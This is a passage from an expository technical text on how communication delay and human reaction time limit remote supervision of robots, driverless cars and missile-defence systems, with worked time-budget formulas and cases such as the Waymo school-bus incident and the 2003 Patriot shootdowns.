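Outside the laboratory, delay probably causes more trouble than these results suggest. Black chose short tasks because long and complicated ones had tired people in preliminary tests. He also stopped and repeated any trial in which a student disturbed the objects badly enough to change the task. His times therefore measure how much delay slows successful work, but not how often it causes failure.

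### When the task does not allow a pause

Korte, Nair and colleagues (2014), in *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency*, studied the same behaviour with surgery in mind. In this work, which the research institute SRI lists among its publications, people used a hand controller to guide a robot arm along a set path. The researchers added delays of up to 2.5 seconds and measured the completion time, the length of the path and the distance from the correct line. (The abstract leaves open whether these delays are one-way or round-trip.)

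When the delay exceeded 1.5 seconds, people began to alternate between moving and pausing. They stayed close to the line but took longer. Korte and colleagues then prevented the pauses by imposing a pace and a 90-second limit. Without pauses, accuracy tended to get much worse beyond 1.5 seconds, and some people did not finish in time. The researchers concluded that the threshold lay between 1.5 and 2.0 seconds.

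That threshold is specific to their task and operators, since experienced people did much better than beginners, but the effect of pacing applies more widely. Move-and-wait lets an operator give up speed to preserve accuracy, but only if nothing important happens while she waits. She can wait six seconds while turning a hand-wheel because it stays where it is, but a bleeding vessel will keep bleeding during the delay. Black's tasks and the paced version of the SRI task therefore represent different kinds of work, and a delay that is merely annoying in one can rule out teleoperation in the other.

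### Predicting the picture

*Review of Teleoperator Research* (Sheridan, 1984) describes a predictor display, which reduces waiting by showing the operator where the robot will be. The operator's commands go to the distant arm and also to a local computer model of it. The computer draws the model as a line figure over the delayed video. The figure moves as soon as the operator does, and the arm in the video follows one round trip later. If the operator stops for that long, the figure and the arm line up.

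She can now make a longer movement before she needs to check it, so N in the equation falls although the delay stays the same. Sheridan reported that at delays of 1 to 3 seconds the display reduced completion times by 50 to 150 percent, but a time can't fall by more than 100 percent. If he meant that tasks took 50 to 150 percent longer without the display, it saved between a third and three-fifths of the time.

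The prediction works well while the arm moves through empty space, where its position depends almost entirely on the commands. It is less reliable during contact. If the gripper catches on the valve's stem, the real arm stops, but a figure based only on the arm's own movements continues through the metal. Black's students would have faced this problem whenever they pressed the gripper into the table, because the figure would have slid sideways while the real gripper stayed stuck. A computer model could include the valve, but this would require knowing the valve's position to within millimetres and how stiffly it turns. Often an operator is needed because this information is not available.

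Sheridan explains that continuously sending contact forces back to the operator's hand makes the system unstable when there is a delay. The push arrives late and moves her hand, which sends the robot a command she did not intend. Engineers have since designed controllers that limit this effect. Hambuchen and colleagues cite a 1999 experiment on the satellite ETS-VII, in which operators with force feedback slid objects along a surface and put a peg in a hole despite a delay of 7 seconds, apparently round-trip.

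### Sending goals instead of motions

Supervisory control reduces the number of exchanges much further. The operator sends a goal such as "grasp the wheel", and the robot makes small corrections without needing the link. The delay is as long as before, but it affects the operator only when she gives a goal or checks a result.

Hambuchen and colleagues compared the two approaches at NASA using Robonaut, a robot with two arms, five-fingered hands and stereo cameras. The task was to grasp a handrail like those astronauts hold outside a space station. An operator first controlled the robot directly, relying on vision alone, and then the robot did the task using its own program.

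| Method | Completion time | Time in contact | Greatest force | Force added up over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct control, no delay | 25 s | 10 s | 117 N | 542 N·s |
| Direct control, 2-second round-trip delay | 48 s | 23 s | 137 N | 1,308 N·s |
| Automated grasp | 35 s | 25 s | 28 N | 330 N·s |

The delay nearly doubled the operator's time. If waiting accounted for all of the increase, she stopped 11 or 12 times, and the automated grasp becomes the quicker method once the round-trip delay exceeds about 0.9 seconds.

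Hambuchen and colleagues treat the last column as a measure of wear and tear. Dividing it by the time in contact gives an average force of 54 newtons without delay and 57 with it. The delayed operator pressed only slightly harder, but for more than twice as long. The program touched the rail for longer than either operator but averaged only 13 newtons, as it could ease off as soon as its sensors registered resistance. It was gentler than even the operator without delay, which supports Sheridan's earlier point that a machine at the site has advantages over a distant person however good the link is.

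The task favoured the program, however. Its designers had given it models of the hand and the handrail, and the rail was rigidly mounted. The program had no comparable preparation for unfamiliar or damaged objects, so the comparison shows only how delay affects a predictable task.

The same team designed a way to give the robot goals without typing them. The supervisor wears a headset and sensing gloves and moves within a virtual copy of the worksite. Software compares her movements with patterns it has learned, such as reaching for a horizontal handrail. When it identifies her intended action with enough confidence, it sends the robot the matching command, for example to grasp that rail. She can then go on to the next step while the robot works through the queued commands.

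Working ahead like this hides the delay, but it depends on each earlier step succeeding. If the robot drops the first handrail, her instructions for the second may no longer make sense. Hambuchen and colleagues expected that the robot would typically need a lot of help from the supervisor when an object was missing from its place. They kept a direct-control mode for errors and for tasks the robot couldn't do, but an operator who uses it must go back to moving and waiting.

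### Driving on Mars

Suppose an operator on Earth drove a rover 100 metres across Mars, stopping every half metre to wait for a new picture. She would need 200 pictures. Waiting for them would take 20 hours when Mars is nearest to Earth and about six days when it is farthest.

Rover teams send a plan for a day at a time, as the controllers of Spirit and Opportunity did. A plan made from old pictures cannot include every rock, so a rover that has to cross unfamiliar ground needs onboard navigation. The rover compares images from two cameras to estimate the distance and height of the ground ahead, rules out paths that are too steep or rough, drives a short way and looks again. A human operator would also move and check in short steps, but the rover waits for its computer between steps rather than for a signal from Earth.

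Communication delay is easier to manage on Mars in one respect, because there is no traffic and the rocks do not move. A rover that cannot find a safe path can usually stop and wait until people have studied its pictures. Long delays are tolerable when a robot has a safe state like this and can detect when to enter it. People still choose the destination and decide how much risk to accept, but they have to foresee a full day's problems, which takes far more preparation than answering questions as they come up. For work on the Moon, where delays last seconds, Hambuchen and colleagues considered a daily plan excessive.

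### Driving a car and advising one

Delays are much shorter on public roads, but the surroundings change much faster. Companies with driverless cars have people either teleoperate the car (remote driving) or help it from a distance while it stays in control (remote assistance).

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey wrote to seven companies to ask how they used remote operators. His office published the findings in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), which includes these one-way delays. A dash means the report lists no figure.

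| Company | Typical one-way delay | Worst one-way delay |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, US centres | 150 ms | – |
| Waymo, overseas centres | 250 ms | – |
| Nuro | 200 ms | – |
| Motional | 300 ms from car to person, 80 ms back | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 ms |
| Aurora and Tesla | – | – |

Markey's office says the range "exposes serious risks" because each company appears to have set its own safety threshold. The office cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that no research or federal standard has established what delay would make remote assistance dangerous. The table alone therefore does not show that any of these services is unsafe.

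During a 300-millisecond delay, a remotely driven car travels 4.7 metres at 35 miles per hour and 1.3 metres at 10 miles per hour. Tesla told Markey that its remote staff can drive its cars at up to 10 miles per hour, which limits how far a car can go before a correction reaches it. Nearly all the other companies stressed that their staff do not drive the cars.

Remote operators can still crash a vehicle at low speed. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes two such crashes in Austin, Texas. In July 2025 a remote operator drove a car over a kerb and into a metal fence, and in January 2026 a remote operator drove another car into a construction barricade at about 9 miles per hour. Both cars had a safety monitor behind the wheel and no passengers. It is unclear from the accounts whether delay contributed to either crash.

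Companies whose remote staff only advise the vehicle argue that delay matters much less to them. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that its staff respond when a car requests information rather than watching the cars continuously, and that the car can reject their suggestions. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) says that Aurora has designed its trucks so that nobody can drive them remotely, and that if a specialist does not answer, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the motorway. Zoox told Markey that its cars would not act on guidance that was out of date and conflicted with reality.

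Markey's office doubts these assurances because they assume a car can always reach a safe place without advice. It also cites a case in which a car followed bad advice.

### The school bus in Austin

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes a case from the morning of 12 January 2026. A school bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. A Waymo car with nobody in it approached from the opposite direction and stopped, as Texas law requires. It was the first vehicle to do so. The car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus,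 and there was no crash.

Markey's office asks whether a slow connection gave the agent outdated information, and whether the agent held a US driving licence. Nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that delay was a factor. The agent was in the United States, where Waymo reports a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds, and the car was stationary while it waited for the agent's answer. Lack of a licence is also an unlikely explanation, since the only staff Waymo does not require to hold a US licence work overseas.

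The case is better evidence against the claim that a car will reject bad advice. A car can do that when the advice contradicts something it perceives clearly, but this car asked because it was unsure about the bus's signals, so it probably had little basis for rejecting a wrong answer about them. Remote assistance is most useful when the car cannot settle a question by itself, which is also when it is least able to catch the person's error. A faster link would not have helped, but a second opinion or a rule to stay put near a possible school bus might have.

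Waymo's cars had also made this mistake because of their software. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), published by the US road safety regulator NHTSA after a filing by Waymo, describes cars that stopped for a school bus and then drove on while its signals were still on. Waymo had updated the software by November 2025, but the January incident happened after that, and Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reports another on 25 March.

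In January Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told CBS News that none of the incidents had led to a collision and that the company's cars were safer around school buses than human drivers (*NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*). On 9 November 2026 the regulator opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles because most of the incidents had happened after the update meant to solve the problem, according to *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (The Straits Times, 2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The NTSB's preliminary account does not give a probable cause, and its own investigation, which CBS News expected to take 12 to 14 months, could last into 2027.

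The published delays also omit much of the time a car may have to wait. In a letter that Interiano reproduces, Markey asked how long a person takes to begin dealing with a car's request, and how long the car takes to act on the answer. Aurora gave no figures, while May Mobility and Waymo gave the time a signal takes to travel between the car and the centre. A person also has to notice the request, look at the scene and decide, which can easily take longer than the signal. A car that has stopped for a bus can wait several seconds for an answer, but a car moving at 35 miles per hour travels almost 16 metres every second.

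## Task speed and the supervisor's time to step in

Even with a perfect connection, a supervisor needs time to stop a robot from doing harm. She has to notice the problem, understand it, decide what to do and act.

### The time budget

The time budget runs from the first visible sign of trouble to the last moment at which anyone can still prevent the harm. Supervision can prevent harm only if

B > t(notice) + t(understand) + t(decide) + t(send) + t(act)

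Here B is the time budget. Sending covers the round-trip delay. Acting covers the time the supervisor takes to move a hand or foot and the time the machine takes to respond.

If the trouble is an obstacle and the remedy is to stop, B is easy to calculate. Suppose the obstacle becomes visible at distance D, and the robot moves at speed v and can slow down at a rate a. It would reach the obstacle after D/v seconds. Stopping takes a distance of v²/2a, which the robot would cover in v/2a seconds at full speed, so the last useful moment comes that much earlier:

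B = D/v − v/2a

A supervisor's time to step in depends on how far ahead a hazard appears as well as on how fast the machine moves. If a pallet falls off a lorry 50 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second) on a dry road, and the car can brake at 7 m/s², it needs 13.8 metres to stop. That leaves a time budget of 2.6 seconds before it must start braking. A warehouse arm that moves a box at 0.25 metres per second and can slow down at 1 m/s² has a budget of 3.9 seconds when a forgotten crate is in its path one metre away. The car is about 56 times as fast as the arm, but its budget is only a third shorter because the pallet comes into view 50 times as far away.

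Whether these budgets are long enough depends on whether the supervisor is already watching. If she is watching a live picture, she might react in 2.25 seconds, an average from driving studies of urgent situations. A round-trip delay of 0.3 seconds and a machine response time of 0.2 seconds bring the total to 2.75 seconds. If she sees nothing until the robot alerts her, she might need 10 seconds, which is a plausible assumption.

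| Situation | Time budget | Supervisor already watching (2.75 s) | Supervisor called in (10 s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car at 50 km/h, obstacle visible at 50 m | 2.6 s | Too late | Too late |
| Car at 50 km/h, obstacle visible at 100 m | 6.2 s | In time | Too late |
| Car at 20 km/h, obstacle visible at 50 m | 8.6 s | In time | Too late |
| Arm at 0.25 m/s, obstacle visible at 1 m | 3.9 s | In time | Too late |
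| Arm at 0.05 m/s, obstacle visible at 1 m | 20 s | In time | In time |

In the first row, the watching supervisor's command comes less than two-tenths of a second too late. The car still hits the pallet, but at about 19 km/h, so a command too late to prevent a collision can still reduce the harm. A computer on the car that reacts in half a second would stop it 29 metres short of the pallet. For this kind of event, the vehicle itself has to react, whatever the supervisor's role.

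### How long people take to take over

The best evidence on how quickly people step in comes from automated cars with a driver on board. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all of them in driving simulators. It defined take-over time as the interval between an alert or a critical event and the driver's first braking, steering or button press. This interval covers noticing, understanding, deciding and starting to act. The studies supplied 520 average times for different conditions, and the mean of those averages was 2.72 seconds.

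The individual averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, partly because the experiments gave people different reasons to hurry. In one, drivers braked for a conspicuous red stop sign after 0.87 seconds on average. In another, drivers given a 60-second countdown took nearly 20 seconds. When Zhang and colleagues sorted the conditions by urgency, the average was 2.25 seconds for high urgency, 3.03 for medium and 3.95 for low.

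The two sides of the inequality are not independent, because drivers tend to take longer to take over when they have more time. An earlier review that Zhang and colleagues summarise found average take-over times of 1.14 seconds when the experiment allowed 3 seconds, and 2.69 seconds when it allowed 6. Doubling the time allowed increased the margin only from about 1.9 to 3.3 seconds. Drivers may have used the rest of the added time well, since people with time to spare check their mirrors and settle into a better driving position. A faster take-over is not necessarily better. Several studies found that people under heavy mental load or with little time responded quickly but dangerously, by braking or swerving too hard.

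An average reaction time is also a poor guide to safety. If the time budget equals a supervisor's average time, she will be late in a large share of cases. Suppose her reaction averages 2.25 seconds with a standard deviation of 0.8 seconds, in the skewed (log-normal) pattern typical of reaction times. With the delays from the link and the machine's response added, she would be too late for the pallet at 50 metres about half the time, and at 100 metres about once in 500 times. Zhang and colleagues found that conditions with longer average times also had more variable ones. They warn that crashes may come from extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, and decline to name a safe time budget. Their averages also leave out people who never responded, which makes responses look faster than they were.

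A remote supervisor also cannot feel the vehicle move. Murphy compares an operator's view through a robot's cameras to looking at a room through a keyhole. If the supervisor was busy with another robot when she was called to step in, she also has no recent memory of the scene.

*How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (Lu, Coster and de Winter, 2017) gives an idea of how long a supervisor may need to understand a situation before stepping in. In the experiment, 34 people watched animated clips of motorway traffic on a monitor, lasting between 1 and 20 seconds, and then placed the surrounding cars on a plan of the road. Their placements improved with clip length up to about 7 to 12 seconds, while their estimates of the other cars' speeds were still improving at 20 seconds.

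The participants started with a blank screen, like a supervisor who has just answered a call, although they were not remote operators and had nothing to control. Their results suggest that the 10 seconds in the table is reasonable for a simple scene but optimistic for a busy one. A supervisor needs to understand much less to press a stop button than to steer through traffic.

### What long quiet periods do to a supervisor

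The times above come from people who knew they were in an experiment and expected something to happen, whereas a supervisor of a reliable robot may have waited weeks before needing to step in.

Psychologists have studied this kind of waiting since the Second World War, when radar operators missed signals towards the end of their watches. Norman Mackworth (1948) had people watch a pointer move round a blank dial in regular steps and report its occasional double steps. They missed more of these after the first half-hour. They could see the double steps clearly, but the steps were rare and they had nothing else to do. This decline mainly lengthens a supervisor's time to notice, and can make the supervisor miss the sign altogether.

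A supervisor can also lose track of what the robot is doing even while she is watching the screen. If she were steering, she would know the current speed, the last obstacle and the next turn because she had just used them. When she only watches, she does not need to keep these in mind, so if something goes wrong she has to work them out, and she takes longer to understand the problem and decide what to do.

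Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, combined 18 experiments to see how performance, workload and awareness change as automation takes over more of a task. More automation improved the joint performance of people and machines in routine operation and tended to reduce people's workload. When the automation failed, however, people who had relied on more of it did worse and were less aware of the situation. This harm was most likely to appear once the automation moved from analysing information to choosing actions. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, that boundary lies near the point where the computer moves from listing options to selecting one.

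Supervisors also get less practice at taking over as robots improve, which is another reason to expect the problem to grow. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers responded about a second faster the second time they had to take over. A supervisor whose robot fails every hour gets plenty of practice, but one whose robot fails once a year is effectively a beginner each time.

Zhang and colleagues could not test the effect of quiet time because the studies often did not record how long the car had driven before the take-over. Their figure of 2.72 seconds may therefore be about right for a driver twenty minutes into a simulator session but much too short for a control-room operator at four in the morning.

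### DarkStar

Murphy uses the April 1996 crash of DarkStar, an uncrewed American reconnaissance aircraft, to show how the terms add up. The aircraft crashed shortly after take-off on its second flight. It normally flew itself, and its operators communicated with it through a satellite relay with a seven-second lag. (Murphy does not specify whether this was one-way or round-trip.) Their display was better suited to engineers diagnosing a fault afterwards than to pilots flying the aircraft in real time. The operators also needed time to switch from monitoring to controlling.

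Each of these problems lengthened a different term. The lag added at least seven seconds to sending, the display slowed understanding, and the interruption delayed the start of everything else. Murphy concludes that the operators, who were experts, could not have taken control in time. If the lag was round-trip, even an operator with instant reactions would have needed more than seven seconds, and there is unlikely to be that much time when an aircraft is in trouble close to the ground. Better training or a better display alone could not have saved the aircraft.

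Murphy calls this the human out-of-the-loop control problem. The person suddenly has to control the machine by hand in circumstances the automation could not handle. The situations that trigger a take-over are harder than average, because the robot has dealt with the easy ones. She advises engineers to build in teleoperation anyway, since they need it to find faults and retrieve stranded robots, but not to count on it as "Plan B" unless they have designed a smooth transfer of control.

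### How far alerts and partial involvement help

A designer can shorten some of these times. In experiments that directly compared kinds of alert, people took control an average of 1.41 seconds sooner with a sound or a vibration than with a visual signal alone, though that figure comes from five or fewer studies. In Zhang and colleagues' statistical model, fitted to all 520 averages, adding a sound reduced the predicted time in a typical urgent case from 2.66 to 2.15 seconds. Saving half a second is useful, since a vehicle moving at 50 km/h travels 7 metres in that time, but it would not be enough for a supervisor who needs 10 seconds.

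Other changes have effects of similar size. People who could anticipate the request, for example from the traffic or a schedule, responded about half a second sooner. Holding a phone or tablet added 1.33 seconds in direct comparisons, and the researchers recommend banning handheld tasks wherever an urgent take-over might occur. They expect driver training and longer-range sensors to help more than new alert designs. A longer-range sensor increases D in the formula, and therefore the budget.

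Alerts can't warn of problems the machine fails to detect, but a person who stays partly involved may notice them. In the same statistical model, drivers who had to watch the road while the car drove itself took over in 1.62 seconds, compared with 2.15 seconds for drivers who were free to look away. Endsley and Kiris (1995) found something similar when an expert system that helped people choose routes failed. People decided more slowly after the failure if the system had been making the choices, and they lost less awareness if they had kept some part in the decision. Murphy says some factories find it more profitable to automate less, because workers who stay involved respond to problems more quickly and correctly.

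The evidence is mixed. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) did not find the trade-off between routine performance and performance during failures when they studied professional operators in a nuclear plant simulator. Many of the experiments that did find it used simplified tasks and people with little experience of them. Trained crews with procedures, colleagues and a wall of instruments may be able to stay aware of the situation in ways that a student at a single screen cannot. Most supervisors of delivery robots probably fall somewhere between the two.

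Partial involvement also takes up the attention that delegation was supposed to free. It suits tasks where problems are frequent or develop over several seconds. If the supervisor has only one second to step in, even a fully involved supervisor with no link delay will usually be too late.

### Missile defence and the Patriot shootdowns

Missile defence is the extreme case because waiting and acting can both kill people. Patriot, a US Army system, tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and launches interceptors at those it classifies as threats. Its operators can either approve each launch themselves or let it fire automatically unless they intervene.

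On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot crew near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both airmen. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, published in 2004, found that Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The aircraft did not answer the electronic query that identifies friendly planes, probably because its equipment had failed. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked information about the wider airspace.

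The crew had about a minute to decide, more than 20 times the average take-over time in the driving studies, and they were already at their consoles. They had enough time to press a button, but not to get the facts they needed to judge the classification. In terms of the inequality, the time to understand exceeded the time available. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But they had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

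On 2 April, another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system misidentified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, a former US defence official, describes the sequence in *Army of None* (2018). A commander ordered the launchers made ready in case the threat proved real, expecting to decide later whether to fire. But the system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

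The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. It judged that the system had intercepted eight of the nine ballistic missiles it engaged and probably the ninth, so its speed had protected people. But the board found the operation too automatic for a war in which most of what the radar detected was friendly, and it recommended more operator involvement. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, and dozens of batteries may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Even a very small error rate per observation could be expected to produce a few shootdowns.

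### What US policy permits

US policy treats short response times as a reason to allow more autonomy. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and engages targets without further input from an operator. It requires senior officials to review most such weapons before development and again before use. The 2023 version exempts operator-supervised systems that select and engage equipment, but not people, to defend a staffed base or a crewed vehicle or ship against time-critical or overwhelmingly numerous attacks. A similar exemption covers the defence of deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels.

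The directive defines an operator-supervised weapon as one designed to let operators step in and stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". This definition makes the time-budget inequality a design requirement. It is in tension with the exemption, because time-critical attacks leave the operator the least time to judge whether the machine has picked the right target.

The requirement makes more sense for a series of shots than for a single one. An operator who cannot assess the first launch may still see its result and stop the system before the fifth, though too late to help the crew of the first aircraft if it was hit by mistake. She then has the time between the first mistake and the next to step in, which could be seconds in a mass attack or days in a quiet sector.

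This policy is under revision. According to Kahn's *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons* (2023), the 2023 text mostly clarified the 2012 original. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days (by 3 September) and a review every year after that. The directive had never before had a fixed revision cycle, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. The exemptions described here are from the 2023 text, and a new version may change them.

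US Senator Gallego (2026) asked in June how the update would prevent friendly-fire deaths caused by autonomous weapons and by systems that only recommend targets. He doubted that 90 days was enough time to analyze the risks. It was sensible to include systems that recommend targets, because the people who attacked the Tornado acted on a classification they had little means of checking.

### What a veto is worth when seconds remain

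On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, a level 5 system acts if the person approves, while a level 6 system acts unless the person objects. The two can produce the same decisions when the supervisor has plenty of time. When the supervisor has too little time to respond, a level 5 system does nothing, while a level 6 system always acts. In that case, the people who chose the level made the decision, perhaps months earlier, though the supervisor's presence can hide this.

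A veto that does arrive in time can also be wrong. Let e be the share of the machine's actions that are mistakes, c the chance that the supervisor stops a mistake in time, and f the chance that she stops a correct action. If a mistake costs H and a blocked correct action costs L, the average benefit of the veto per action is

e × c × H − (1 − e) × f × L

Suppose the machine is wrong once in 1,000 times, and the supervisor catches half of its mistakes but also blocks 1 percent of its correct actions. The supervisor's veto is then worth having only if a mistake does at least 20 times as much harm as a blocked correct action. A warehouse arm easily meets that condition, since an unnecessary stop wastes a few seconds and a collision could injure someone. A missile battery may not, because blocking a correct launch can let a missile through to a barracks. With less time to decide, the supervisor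 catches fewer mistakes and blocks more correct actions, and both make the veto less useful.

This calculation leaves out accountability, which is one reason armed forces want a person in charge. But a person who had two seconds and a single symbol on a screen can hardly be held accountable for the outcome in the way someone with the facts and time to weigh them could.

### Moving decisions to before the task starts

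The supervisor has most time before the robot moves, so she can often do more good by setting limits than by standing ready to intervene. The formula for the time budget turns directly into a speed limit. If she needs T seconds in total, the robot's speed must satisfy

v < √(a²T² + 2aD) − aT

If a car can see 50 metres ahead, a watching supervisor who needs 2.75 seconds to react can step in in time at speeds up to about 48 km/h, while one who needs 10 seconds can do so only up to 17 km/h. For the arm with one metre of warning, the limit with a 10-second reaction is 10 centimetres per second. These limits are generous because they use average reaction times. A careful operator would calculate them using a slow reaction time instead.

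If the work is uneconomic at a speed that gives the supervisor time to step in, the robot must react to sudden obstacles automatically. The supervisor can still decide in which streets and weather a self-driving car may operate, or which parts of the floor a robot arm must keep out of, and have the machine stop by itself at the boundary. Whether stopping is safe depends on the hazard. The US directive on autonomous weapons similarly requires them to complete an engagement within the time and area that commanders intended, or else break it off or ask for further instructions.

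Some decisions cannot be made in advance because they depend on facts that do not exist yet. Nobody could have determined beforehand that a particular radar track on 23 March would be a Tornado with a faulty transponder. But people could decide beforehand how much evidence the computer needed before it classified something as a missile. Patriot's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the British inquiry thought they should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq. If a limit set in advance is too loose, a computer acting on it does damage faster than a person could, and nobody reconsiders the limit at the time.

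A speed limit also does little once the robot is touching something. When the gripper has hold of the hand-wheel, D is close to zero, so the supervisor has almost no time to step in, however slowly the arm moves. A stiff arm pressing on steel can build up a damaging force in a fraction of a second, so the useful limit is on how hard it may push.

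## Contact, force and fine manipulation

A position error of a few millimetres usually does no harm while a gripper moves through empty air, but once the gripper holds a steel hand-wheel, the same error makes it exert a force on the wheel.

### How a small error becomes a large force

An arm's motors push towards the position in their latest command. If something solid is in the way, the arm stops short and keeps pushing. Over small distances, the arm and the obstacle behave like a spring:

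F = k × x

Here x is the distance between the commanded position and the point where the arm stopped, and k is the stiffness. Suppose k is 50 newtons per millimetre. If the operator commands a position 2 millimetres inside the metal, the arm presses on it with 100 newtons, about the weight of 10 kilograms. She would struggle to see this on camera, because a gripper resting lightly on the rim looks almost the same.

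The force also builds up quickly. If the commanded position keeps advancing at 5 centimetres per second after the gripper touches the rim, the force passes 100 newtons in 40 milliseconds. Even with no delay on the link, an operator who takes a quarter of a second to react will have commanded 12.5 millimetres too much, enough to produce 625 newtons. In practice, something would probably slip, stall or break before the force got that high. Brooks and Sheridan protected each joint of their arm with a fuse, and fitted weaker fuses for inexperienced operators.

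One remedy is to pass the force back to the operator's hand. The system in *Performance evaluation of a six-axis generalized force-reflecting teleoperator* sampled its signals 1,000 times a second and took 5 milliseconds to compute each response. That speed is hard to match over a long link, and force feedback over such a link can make the arm unstable.

Steering guidance does not fully replace the sense of touch. *Grabbing Rock in Deep Sea Mining* (2012), a student thesis, compared natural force feedback with haptic shared control, in which software guides the operator through forces on the controls. Force feedback reduced how far the machine tilted when it met the ground, and kept it from falling over in trials designed to surprise operators. The guidance reduced the operators' effort, but it reduced the tilt only when they also had force feedback.

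### Closing the force loop on the robot

The other remedy is local force control, in which the robot measures the force and corrects its own position. In a simple version, the arm moves at a speed of

v = g × (F wanted − F measured)

The person sets the force the arm should apply. Many times a second, the computer subtracts the force measured by the arm's sensor from this target and adjusts the arm. If the target is 20 newtons and the sensor reads 30, the result is negative and the arm backs away.

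This loop has the same kind of stability limit as an operator correcting from a delayed picture. The product g × k × d must stay below about 1.57, where d is now the time between a change in force and the arm's response. At a stiffness of 50 newtons per millimetre, a computer that responds in 5 milliseconds can back the arm away at up to 6.3 millimetres per second for each newton of excess force. A person who needs a quarter of a second can back it away at only 0.13 millimetres per second for each newton, so the computer can correct 50 times as strongly. A softer arm lowers k, which makes the loop easier for both to keep stable. The remote arm in *Model Based Teleoperation To Eliminate Feedback Delay* (1993) had a flexible wrist whose sensors could monitor an impact wrench or a winch without any sensors on the tools.

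Superman, the MIT system, used a cruder form of local force control. Its motors pushed in proportion to the gap between each joint's commanded and actual positions, so the computer could use the gap to measure force. Brooks and Sheridan left out a common refinement that increases the push until the gap closes, because it would have removed this measure. If the force on any joint became too high while a program was running, the computer sounded an alarm, backed the arm away to relieve the pressure and waited for the operator. Brooks and Sheridan later recommended force sensors in the wrist instead.

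A robot can also use force readings to monitor a task's progress. Superman's program for putting a bolt into a nut gave the bolt one full turn while checking the resistance. High resistance meant the threads had crossed. After the turn, the program pulled back gently on the bolt. If the bolt came away easily, the threads had not caught. Otherwise, the program kept turning the bolt until it reached the specified tightness.

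The program for opening a valve turned the wheel half a turn at a time and was written to treat high resistance as a sign that the valve was fully open. If a rusty wheel had jammed halfway, the program would still have displayed "VALVE OPEN". Local force control would have protected the stem from damage, but someone would still have had to check whether water was flowing.

Touch can replace vision during a precise movement. *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation* (McCandlish, 1966) describes a two-dimensional simulation at MIT in which people placed a block in a narrow hole. They could call up a routine that lowered the block until it touched the ground and recorded the height. The routine then lifted the block, moved it a little to the right and lowered it again, repeating this until the block came to rest lower than before, which meant it was in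 the hole. The results, from three subjects, suggested that such routines had some advantages when the task was difficult to control directly.

### Six tasks timed at MIT

Brooks and Sheridan tested the idea on a real arm, using six tasks they considered typical of undersea work. The operator chose between four manual modes. In master–slave control, she moved a replica arm, with or without force feedback. In rate control, she set the arm's speed with a joystick or with switches that each moved the arm in one direction or turned it about one axis. Brooks and Sheridan ranked these modes by complexity, from master–slave control with force feedback (the simplest) to the switches.

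Each task began from a set position, and people did it with one or two camera views. The link had no delay and the picture was continuous, which Brooks and Sheridan called the "best case" for manual control.

| Task | What it involved | Manual modes that supervisory control did not beat on time |
|---|---|---|
| Fetching a tool | Going to a rack, seating the tool's handle firmly in the gripper and bringing it back | Master–slave with force feedback |
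| Returning a tool | Fitting the handle onto two pins about 3 mm thick | Master–slave with force feedback |
| Removing a nut | Unscrewing a nut without dropping it | Master–slave with force feedback |
| Sampling | Sorting 13 scattered blocks into two buckets by size | Master–slave with or without force feedback |
| Operating a valve | Finding the valve and opening or closing it | With one camera, none. With two, the simpler modes |
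| Digging | Filling a bucket with plastic beads, in about nine scoops | Master–slave with or without force feedback |

Their abstract concludes that supervisory control can improve on every manual mode except master–slave control with force feedback. This fairly summarizes the three tasks with tools and nuts, but it overstates the benefit of supervisory control for sampling and digging and understates it for the valve seen through one camera.

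The reason lies in how the work was divided. Brooks and Sheridan split the time for each task into two parts:

total time = time to locate the target + time to do the work

Under supervisory control, the operator located the nut by hand and the computer then removed it, using the force reading to determine whether the nut was free. An operator who removed the nut herself under rate control had to judge this from the picture. An operator with force feedback could already feel whether the nut was free, so the program added little.

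In sampling, the operator still had to grasp every block, because each was in a different place. The computer took over only the trip to the bucket, which was easy with a replica arm. Picking up loose blocks didn't require a sense of force. In digging, positioning the shovel took only a small part of the time, so the result depended mostly on the speed of the computer's fixed scooping routine. An operator with a replica arm could scoop faster.

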